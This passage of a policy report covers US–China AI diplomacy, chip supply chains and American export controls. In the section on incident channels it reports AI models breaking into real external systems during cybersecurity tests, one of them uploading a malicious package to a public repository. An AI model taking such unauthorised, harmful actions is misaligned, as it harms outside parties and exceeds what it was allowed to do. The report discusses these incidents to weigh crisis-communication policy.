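It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month, and there seems to be no public report of a meeting separate from the leaders' own in Shenzhen. The Korea Times took the American text to mean that the leaders' meeting was the exchange, and on that reading it did happen, in a very limited form. Abiri suggests a more substantial topic for the next round, which is what developers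 must do before they release a system.

The two governments also do not appear to have named the people who will staff the incident channel. The Chinese commerce ministry said it would follow up through the trade consultations, so trade officials may remain in charge. Their direct access to both leaders is valuable, but they would not normally investigate a computer intrusion at night, and a tariff dispute could interrupt their work. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended talks with Washington on subjects as remote from Taiwan as climate change.

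### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the United States and China agreed to draw up an action plan for their "relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This was the meeting's firmest result. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

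Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more important result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then mentions only "major military actions", and later says "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two might not.

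The Chinese account is weaker on this point. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but presents this as his own appeal. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentions. It seems safest to say that both leaders support human control in general, and that an American official says they agreed to apply it to military decisions.

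If the promise is real, it goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake, but would do little about the fear of domination, because a president can still order an attack with humans involved at every step. In the same interview, Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

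### What an incident channel can and cannot do

Several accidents in 2026 showed why a channel might be useful. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

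People all over the world download software from public repositories. If a Chinese laboratory had installed such a package, its security staff would have found skilfully written malicious code that came from a leading American AI company and contained no ransom demand. They could reasonably have taken it for the start of a sabotage campaign.

A US–China channel is far more useful for passing evidence than for passing assurances. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion was deliberate sabotage, and Washington calls to say that it was a test gone wrong. An innocent government would make that call 95% of the time, and a guilty one might make it 80% of the time, because the excuse is easy to make. The call would therefore lower the chance of sabotage only to about 27%. If Washington also sent detailed test records, which an innocent government could supply 95% of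 the time and a guilty one could fake only 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 4%.

Companies, not governments, hold the useful records, which might also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Washington would therefore need a quick way to get them and a rule about how much to share.

Once a channel exists, silence is also evidence. In the same example, the chance of sabotage rises to 63% if Washington doesn't call. That is a fair inference if Washington knows about the accident. But if the company hasn't noticed what its model did, an innocent government will stay silent and look guilty, so the affected country should be able to ask first.

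A channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel also can't stop a deliberate attack, show whether a country is keeping to a limit, or give either side a reason to slow down. But it could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, which would be well worth the small cost of running it.

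Such accidents can also harm other countries, which a channel between Washington and Beijing does not help. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Washington may be the main obstacle. The Trump administration refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (as did Britain, under an earlier prime minister), and that September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that America rejected centralised international control of AI. A voluntary agreement to report incidents would fall far short of such control, so it is probably the part of the Compact with the best chance of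 American support.

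## The chip supply chain and how control of it becomes leverage

Unlike an incident channel, which can prevent a misunderstanding, control of the chip supply chain can change how much computing power each country has, because no country makes advanced AI chips on its own. The United States and its partners control most of the steps in making them, while China refines most of the minerals those steps need.

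### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large pieces of silicon called logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. Nvidia designs the logic dies with specialised software that arranges billions of transistors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, then uses lithography machines to print the design on silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it.

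Memory makers produce HBM by stacking memory dies. In a step called packaging, TSMC places the logic and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Other companies build the finished chips into servers, and data centres provide the power and cooling.

In the table below, the shares for memory and minerals come from Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Nvidia's share from Epoch AI, and TSMC's from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The last column is a rough estimate of how long a large industrial country would need to replace lost suppliers with something comparable.

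| Step | Leading firms and countries | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon (US) | Nvidia: over 60% of AI computing power | 3–5 years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Together, nearly all software for advanced chips | 5–10 years |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All EUV machines | 5–10 years or more |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC: 72.5% of contract chipmaking | 3–5 years with foreign machines, perhaps 10 without |
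| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | South Korean firms: about 85%; Micron: 15% | 3–5 years |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | TSMC: most packaging of AI chips | 2–3 years |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan), Dell (US) | Taiwanese firms: most assembly of AI servers | 1–2 years |
| Power equipment | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi (Japan) | Together, most large gas turbines | 3–5 years |
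| Refined minerals | China | 79% of germanium; nearly all dysprosium and terbium | About 8 years if it takes a new mine |

The estimates for lithography, memory and minerals have the best support. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030, and that Chinese HBM is two generations behind. The eight-year estimate for minerals is the International Energy Agency's average for rare earth mines outside China. The other estimates are closer to guesses, and they depend on which country loses its suppliers. For example, an American company that could not buy from Nvidia might turn to Google, but a Chinese company probably could not.

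Chipmakers with similar market shares can have very different technology. Samsung's technology is far more advanced than that of China's SMIC, but their market shares are close. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9% of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026 and SMIC had 5.4%. Much of SMIC's growth came from parts for PCs, supporting chips and flash memory. Samsung and Intel both brought devices made with the newest, 2-nanometre generation of technology to market early in the year, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). They are the most likely substitutes for TSMC, though neither could soon match its volume. Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still needs to raise the proportion of its newest chips that work.

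The scarcest part limits how many AI chips can be made, so a state can limit a rival's output by controlling that part alone. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited production in 2025, while logic dies did not. Epoch AI also found that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of that year, compared with 13–14% for logic dies. South Korea, as a memory producer, may therefore matter nearly as much as Taiwan, although it gets less attention.

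A shortage gives a rival leverage only if the rival controls the supply. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough electricity by 2030 for more than twice America's projected data centre capacity. Much of that advantage disappears, however, because Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power. America's weakness in electricity comes largely from slow permits, queues for grid connections and equipment backlogs, over which Beijing has little control.

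China has more influence over cheap components. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from a commission that advises Congress, warns that Chinese circuit boards inside electronics from all over the world leave the US exposed. The commission expects older types of chip to become another vulnerability. China already made 40% of these chips in 2025, by Rhodium Group's count, and could have half the world's capacity by 2030.

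China is strongest in refined minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that Rhodium Group calls strategic. Chipmaking machines contain rare earth magnets, and the optical fibres that connect AI servers have germanium in their cores. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary rack.

The United States, Canada and Belgium already produce some germanium, but at too small a scale to compete with China. Rhodium Group suggests that data centre companies could promise to buy it at a minimum price. This would cost little by the AI industry's standards because the world uses so little germanium, but new production would still take time.

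### When control becomes leverage

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such concentration gives governments power. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to rely on a few central hubs. A government with authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as "a bargaining advantage over others".

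One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. Lawfare reports that in 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks as part of sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme.

According to Farrell and Newman, a government needs more than an economically important hub to gain leverage. It also needs legal authority over the hub and institutions that can use it. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together. The main chokepoints in chipmaking are spread over the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so a complete cut-off needs their cooperation or heavy American pressure. Beijing controls a smaller part of the chain, but its control is easier to use because it can restrict refined minerals by itself.

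Sales records help outsiders estimate a country's computing power, which would make it easier to judge how fast a rival could progress. But a country that loses its foreign suppliers will make more of its own chips, and outsiders will then learn less from sales records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

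Control of a chokepoint gives a state leverage in a dispute when:

- few suppliers control the step;
- the target cannot replace them quickly;
- the state that cuts off supply can bear the cost;
- the target believes that supply will resume if it complies.

The chip industry largely meets the first two conditions, lithography more fully than servers. Both countries are vulnerable to disruptions in chip supply, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure at 2.7 times America's.

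The cost to the supplier is harder to judge. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together gain about $62 billion, and Chinese companies about $9 billion. A country that acts alone therefore gives its allies a commercial reason not to join it.

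These figures cover all kinds of chips and come from ITIF, a think tank that wants minimal export controls. Withholding only AI chips would probably cost much less at present. According to 蘇, TSMC's advanced production lines were running at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so Nvidia could probably find other buyers for most of the chips it didn't sell to China. Toolmakers that rely heavily on Chinese customers would find it harder to replace them.

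### Why the promise to restore supply matters

The last condition separates bargaining from denial. A state that bargains wants something in return for supplying chips, such as a limit on AI training or access for inspectors, while a state that practises denial wants its rival to have fewer chips whatever it does in return.

Suppose a cut-off costs the target L and the concession would cost it K. If the target concedes, it expects supply to resume with probability p. Refusing costs L, while conceding costs K plus (1 − p)L, so conceding is better when

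p > K / L

If L is 100 and K is 40, the target will concede only if it is more than 40% confident that supply will resume. If it thinks the supplier wants to hold it back regardless, p is zero and it will not concede, however much the cut-off hurts.

Leverage also declines as the target finds substitutes. Suppose a replacement would take four years and the loss of 100 is spread evenly over them, at 25 a year. After two years only 50 of the loss remains, so the target would need to be more than 80% confident that the promise would be kept. After two and a half years the target would lose more by conceding than from the rest of the cut-off, so even a completely reliable promise would not be enough.

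Iran's experience shows why such promises are hard to believe. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed American sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, and European governments protested. China could reasonably worry that a future president would also cancel a bargain over chips after China had made its concessions. This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, applied to trade.

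Even an unused chokepoint encourages rivals to look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure for international trade and made extensive plans to use it against enemies. Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea cables by trying to develop wireless, according to research that Farrell and Newman cite. In The Cairo Review, Triolo points to Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China as a similar response to American controls.

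### How quickly a cut-off takes effect

Cutting off a country's supply of new AI chips leaves it with the ones it already has, but new deliveries are very large compared with the installed stock. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

At a steady growth rate, the total ever sold also doubles every nine months, so about half of it was sold in the last nine months. Epoch AI's estimate that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year gives nearly the same share, 51%. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce about 23 million more in 2026.

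Suppose a country's computing power has been growing at this pace when it loses all new supply. Nine months later it has half of what it would have had, and after 18 months a quarter. If it can replace a fraction h of the lost deliveries, its share of what it would have had after t months is

h + (1 − h) × 2^(−t/9)

| Lost deliveries replaced | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
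|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 81% | 63% | 53% |

Cutting off the supply of new chips is a weak response to a sudden bid for superintelligence. If the cut-off began on the first day of a six-month intelligence recursion, the developer would still end with 63% of the computing power it had expected to have by then, and no less than it started with. Sabotage can destroy or disable chips already in use, but with a much greater risk of war. A cut-off does far more damage in a race that lasts several years.

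Fast growth also makes restored supply valuable. If deliveries resumed after 18 months at the level they would otherwise have reached, the country would be back to 81% of its expected total after another 18 months. The supplier can therefore offer a real reward for compliance, if the country believes the offer.

These results depend on growth continuing. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time rose to 18 months, a country without new supply would have half its expected computing power after 18 months instead of a quarter.

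The calculation also assumes that the installed chips keep working, which is reasonable over a year or two. It is less reasonable to assume this of the machines that make them. Rhodium Group warns that without foreign parts and servicing, advanced chipmaking tools in China could degrade and eventually fail. Cutting off servicing would therefore reduce China's ability to make chips on machines it already owns.

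### What weakens a cut-off

Home production matters most in the long run, because the share in the formula gradually approaches h. China's home production is still small, with Huawei on course to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Smuggling has probably made a bigger difference so far. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Legal sales elsewhere double every nine months, and smugglers would struggle to keep up, but a modest number of smuggled chips could still supply one important project.

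Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, which American rules generally permitted when Epoch AI examined smuggling in April 2026. Renting makes export controls less effective at denying China computing power, but it can give the supplier more leverage, because a cloud company can end a customer's access almost at once, whereas Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. A developer that rents most of its computing power could lose it in the middle of a training run, so the supplier could threaten the computing power the developer already uses as well as its future supply.

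Better algorithms let a country do more with the chips it has. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a technique that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra computing power. That gain would make up for roughly three months of the growth that a full cut-off would prevent. Such techniques may do little to close the gap between the two countries, though, because competitors can often copy them.

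Even so, better algorithms can eventually make up for missing chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs four times the computing power that a country has, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. The country could then build the model after two years without any new chips. It might be far behind its rival by then, but if the main danger is loss of control, the delay would not make the model any safer.

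## Denying chips: American export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has used its hold on the chip supply chain mainly to keep computing power away from China. It has rarely offered chips in return for Chinese action on AI. Whether denial makes the rivalry safer depends partly on how well the controls work, and Washington has changed them many times.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It mostly judges chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

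A chip above the limit needs an export licence. BIS refuses nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" gives a seller that meets certain conditions a real chance of approval.

Other controls depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, and in September 2025 it applied the same requirement to firms that listed companies own by half or more. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. According to Policy Risk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*, the rule will return on 10 November 2026 unless Washington extends the suspension.

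TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so American law also has to cover foreign-made goods. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with American software or machinery. For advanced chips, the rule applies to deliveries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

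The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the machines that make chips as well as the chips themselves. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened these controls in December 2024 and extended American authority over equipment made abroad. Some senators still think allied governments' controls are too loose. One proposal would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

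### From the first controls to the H200

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that combined a high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed but had slower links. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's total processing performance (TPP) but fast memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them.

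The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By that time Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. The large orders Nvidia had hoped for never came, and it sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter it reported that November, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

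In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Congress was unhappy, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licences for certain chip exports (Roll Call, 2026). Its chairman, Brian Mast, also wanted Congress to be able to block individual sales.

### What may be sold to China now

The current policy comes from Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January. BIS will consider a sale to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The seller must also show that:

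- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out;
- exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- China will receive no more than half as many units of that product as American customers have;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access.

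The first condition prevents Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit. The 50% cap is looser than it sounds, because it applies to each product separately and American customers are moving to newer products. None of the conditions requires China to change how it develops AI.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through America, where the government collects its 25% tariff, on their way to China. H200s shipped to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do other chips that need a licence. The changes BIS made in November 2026 do not appear to affect any of this, so a Chinese company may still receive H200s if BIS approves the sale.

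Approvals have been generous, though well below what companies asked for. In the six months from December 2025, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which accompanied Mast's release of the licence records on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

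Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter. It did not explain why, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

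For now, then, China's own government probably limits the supply of H200s more than Washington does.

### The rule on overseas data centres

American controls already applied to Chinese companies outside China. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery of controlled chips. But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from, say, a Malaysian company.

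On 16 November, BIS moved to close this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to firms with a headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies also need a licence to start using chips that are already abroad for this purpose.

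"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, counted across all the sites that an operator links together. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, 760 chips would take more than 12 years to finish a frontier run that 100,000 could finish in five weeks. The limit is also well below the 32 million TPP of the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and small models, but not for frontier training.

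The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporters report the sales. A separate change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Chips for systems that recommend products or posts to users are also exempt. BIS considers these systems harmless, but a Chinese internet company could be tempted to use the chips for something else.

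Under its own text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November, although ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) described it as effective immediately on 16 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese firms have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the rule's text gives it only to these data centres. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

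The rule therefore took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had warned of countermeasures two days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

American policy may not have settled yet. In an unusual announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the drafting of its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. On 20 November Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes much further than the rule, and added that he had not yet briefed his officials.

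### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to tell renting chips from smuggling them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American authorities suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China itself. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

At an assumed cost of $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 chips, nearly half of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. No public evidence shows how many went to China, and most or all may have stayed in the declared data centres.

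EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. In its public statement, it did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia.

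The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Lutnick put diplomacy ahead of enforcement in a case that may have involved hundreds of thousands of chips.

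Before the new rule, a company like Megaspeed could explain a very large order by pointing to its Chinese rental customers. Now a company that gives this explanation has to apply for a licence, which should make diversion somewhat harder to hide. A smuggler can still lie about its customers, and BIS would need inspectors, or chips that report their location, to detect the lie.

### What the controls have achieved

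China has a large shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. If those made up about a third of China's total, it had about 2 million at the end of 2025, or about 13% of the world's more than 15 million. Epoch AI's low and high estimates, which differ more than fivefold, would put China's share at about 11% and 20%. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

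Chinese factories are far from replacing the chips that the controls block. Huawei would produce at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output. Memory is probably the tighter limit, because Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still two generations behind. The case that the controls have worked is therefore stronger for chipmaking machines and memory than for finished chips, which smugglers can carry and cloud companies can rent out.

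The lag between the two countries' AI models is much smaller. In April, CAISI estimated it at about eight months. In a letter on 12 November, a group of senators cited estimates of six to nine months, though EconoTimes' report gives no method for them.

The rest of the world has about 6.5 times as many chips as China, and the total has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a country's models depended only on how many chips it had, China would be about two years behind. Chinese developers have made up most of that difference because they rent chips abroad, use efficient methods and learn from American models, and because American companies use many of their own chips to serve customers. So a given reduction in chips probably causes a much smaller reduction in what Chinese models can do.

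China has caught up a great deal since 2022, as critics of the controls note. But judging the controls means comparing its progress with what it would have achieved if it could have bought as many chips as it wanted, which nobody can observe. The researcher Kwan Yee Ng has said that Chinese developers lack the chips to stake everything on huge training runs, which is some evidence that the controls matter.

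### Whether a wider lead makes the race safer

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), Mast warns that China would probably overtake America if Nvidia could sell to it freely. The argument about stability adds that a leader who is comfortably ahead can slow down and make its AI safe without losing its lead.

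The licence records allow a rough estimate of how much time is at stake. Suppose China began 2026 with 2 million H100-equivalents, Huawei adds 900,000 during the year, and each American chip counts as one H100-equivalent. This leaves out smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers.

| American chips delivered in 2026 | China's total at the end of the year | Growth brought forward, at 2.5-fold a year |
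|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | – |
| 879,000, as BIS approved | 3.8 million | 3–4 months |
| 3.4 million, as companies requested | 6.3 million | 10 months |

If a two-year shortage of chips corresponds to a model lag of only eight months, these gains would be worth roughly one month and three months of AI progress. The conversion is crude, because extra chips may be worth more to a country that is short of them. Still, it suggests that withholding even the full 3.4 million chips would add only a few months to the American lead. Those months could be very valuable just before an intelligence recursion, when a cautious leader would most want to pause.

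The safety benefit of export controls also depends on the leader using the extra time to make its AI safer. A leading American company's closest competitor is probably another American company, so weakening China does little to reduce the leading company's pressure to race. Export controls would do much more for safety if Washington also made American companies slow down together.

A second argument is that denying chips keeps some developers out of the race, which would make an agreement easier. In the earlier example, where each Chinese company has an 85% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 44% with five companies and 72% with two. Washington has approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and each sale could help one more developer approach the frontier. Scarcity could also concentrate China's remaining chips in a few companies, though that might produce the kind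 of state-led project Washington fears, which does not seem to exist today.

Export controls could also make a war more likely. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's three beliefs, China saw a 50% chance that America would gain a decisive advantage if AI offered one, and so put its own chance of being dominated at 15%. If export controls raise that 50% to 80%, the chance of being dominated rises to 24%. That is above the 20% at which an attack became the better option, even though America's intentions have not changed.

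American officials have done little to calm this fear. Even the January rule, which loosened the controls, cites the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". BIS said the November rule was meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips. BIS has military reasons for this, including concerns about cyberattacks and weapons design, but a Chinese government that already expects the worst will see it as a plan to keep China behind.

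A wider American lead gives the United States more time, but it also makes China more afraid. Denying chips is therefore most stabilising if superintelligence is likely to go wrong by accident and the United States would use the extra time to prevent that. It is most dangerous if China is close to believing that it must act before America wins. A promise of restraint would help reduce that danger, but Washington has not offered one alongside the controls.

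### Whether the controls are something to trade

Supporters of the controls can also argue that the restrictions give Washington something to offer China. But a threat or a reward works only if China believes that its behaviour will change American policy, and the record so far gives it little reason to believe this. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), Moolenaar describes the most advanced chips as "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". If that were settled policy, China could not gain access to those chips by making concessions.

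In practice the export controls are negotiable. Trump opened H200 sales in return for a 25% tariff, after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia. BIS tightened the rules again amid the Megaspeed scandal. Neither change had anything to do with whether China was developing AI more carefully. Beijing could reasonably conclude that its access to chips depends on American trade politics, and that it had better build its own.

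The controls on chips seem to have sped up China's effort to make its own by giving Huawei customers who would once have bought from Nvidia. But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and it has kept pushing for one even when Washington offered to sell. The controls on chipmaking machines slow that effort by making it harder for Chinese factories to meet the new demand. China would probably replace American chips even more slowly if Washington kept the machine controls but sold it more chips, which is close to what Nvidia wants.

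### The case for selling chips to keep China dependent

In April, Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that if Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses the customers and revenue it needs to improve, and Washington keeps a supply it could later cut off. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the Trump administration also says the chips on offer are generations behind the latest technology.

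The argument has some force. China can hardly fear losing chips it never receives, so denying it all chips leaves America with less to threaten to withhold. Legal sales, unlike smuggling, also leave records that Washington can use.

Washington cannot let American firms sell China enough chips to crowd out Huawei without giving up much of its lead in computing power. If the 879,000 chips BIS approved all reached China in a year when Huawei made 900,000, American firms would supply about half of China's new computing power, and Huawei would still have plenty of business. To make China dependent on them, American firms would have to sell far more. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to export would raise the American share to nearly 80%, but they would also more than double China's total.

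The H200 is still a capable chip by Chinese standards, though it may be old by American ones. The H200s approved for export over six months have about as much computing power in total as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. Ending exports later would also affect only future growth and repairs.

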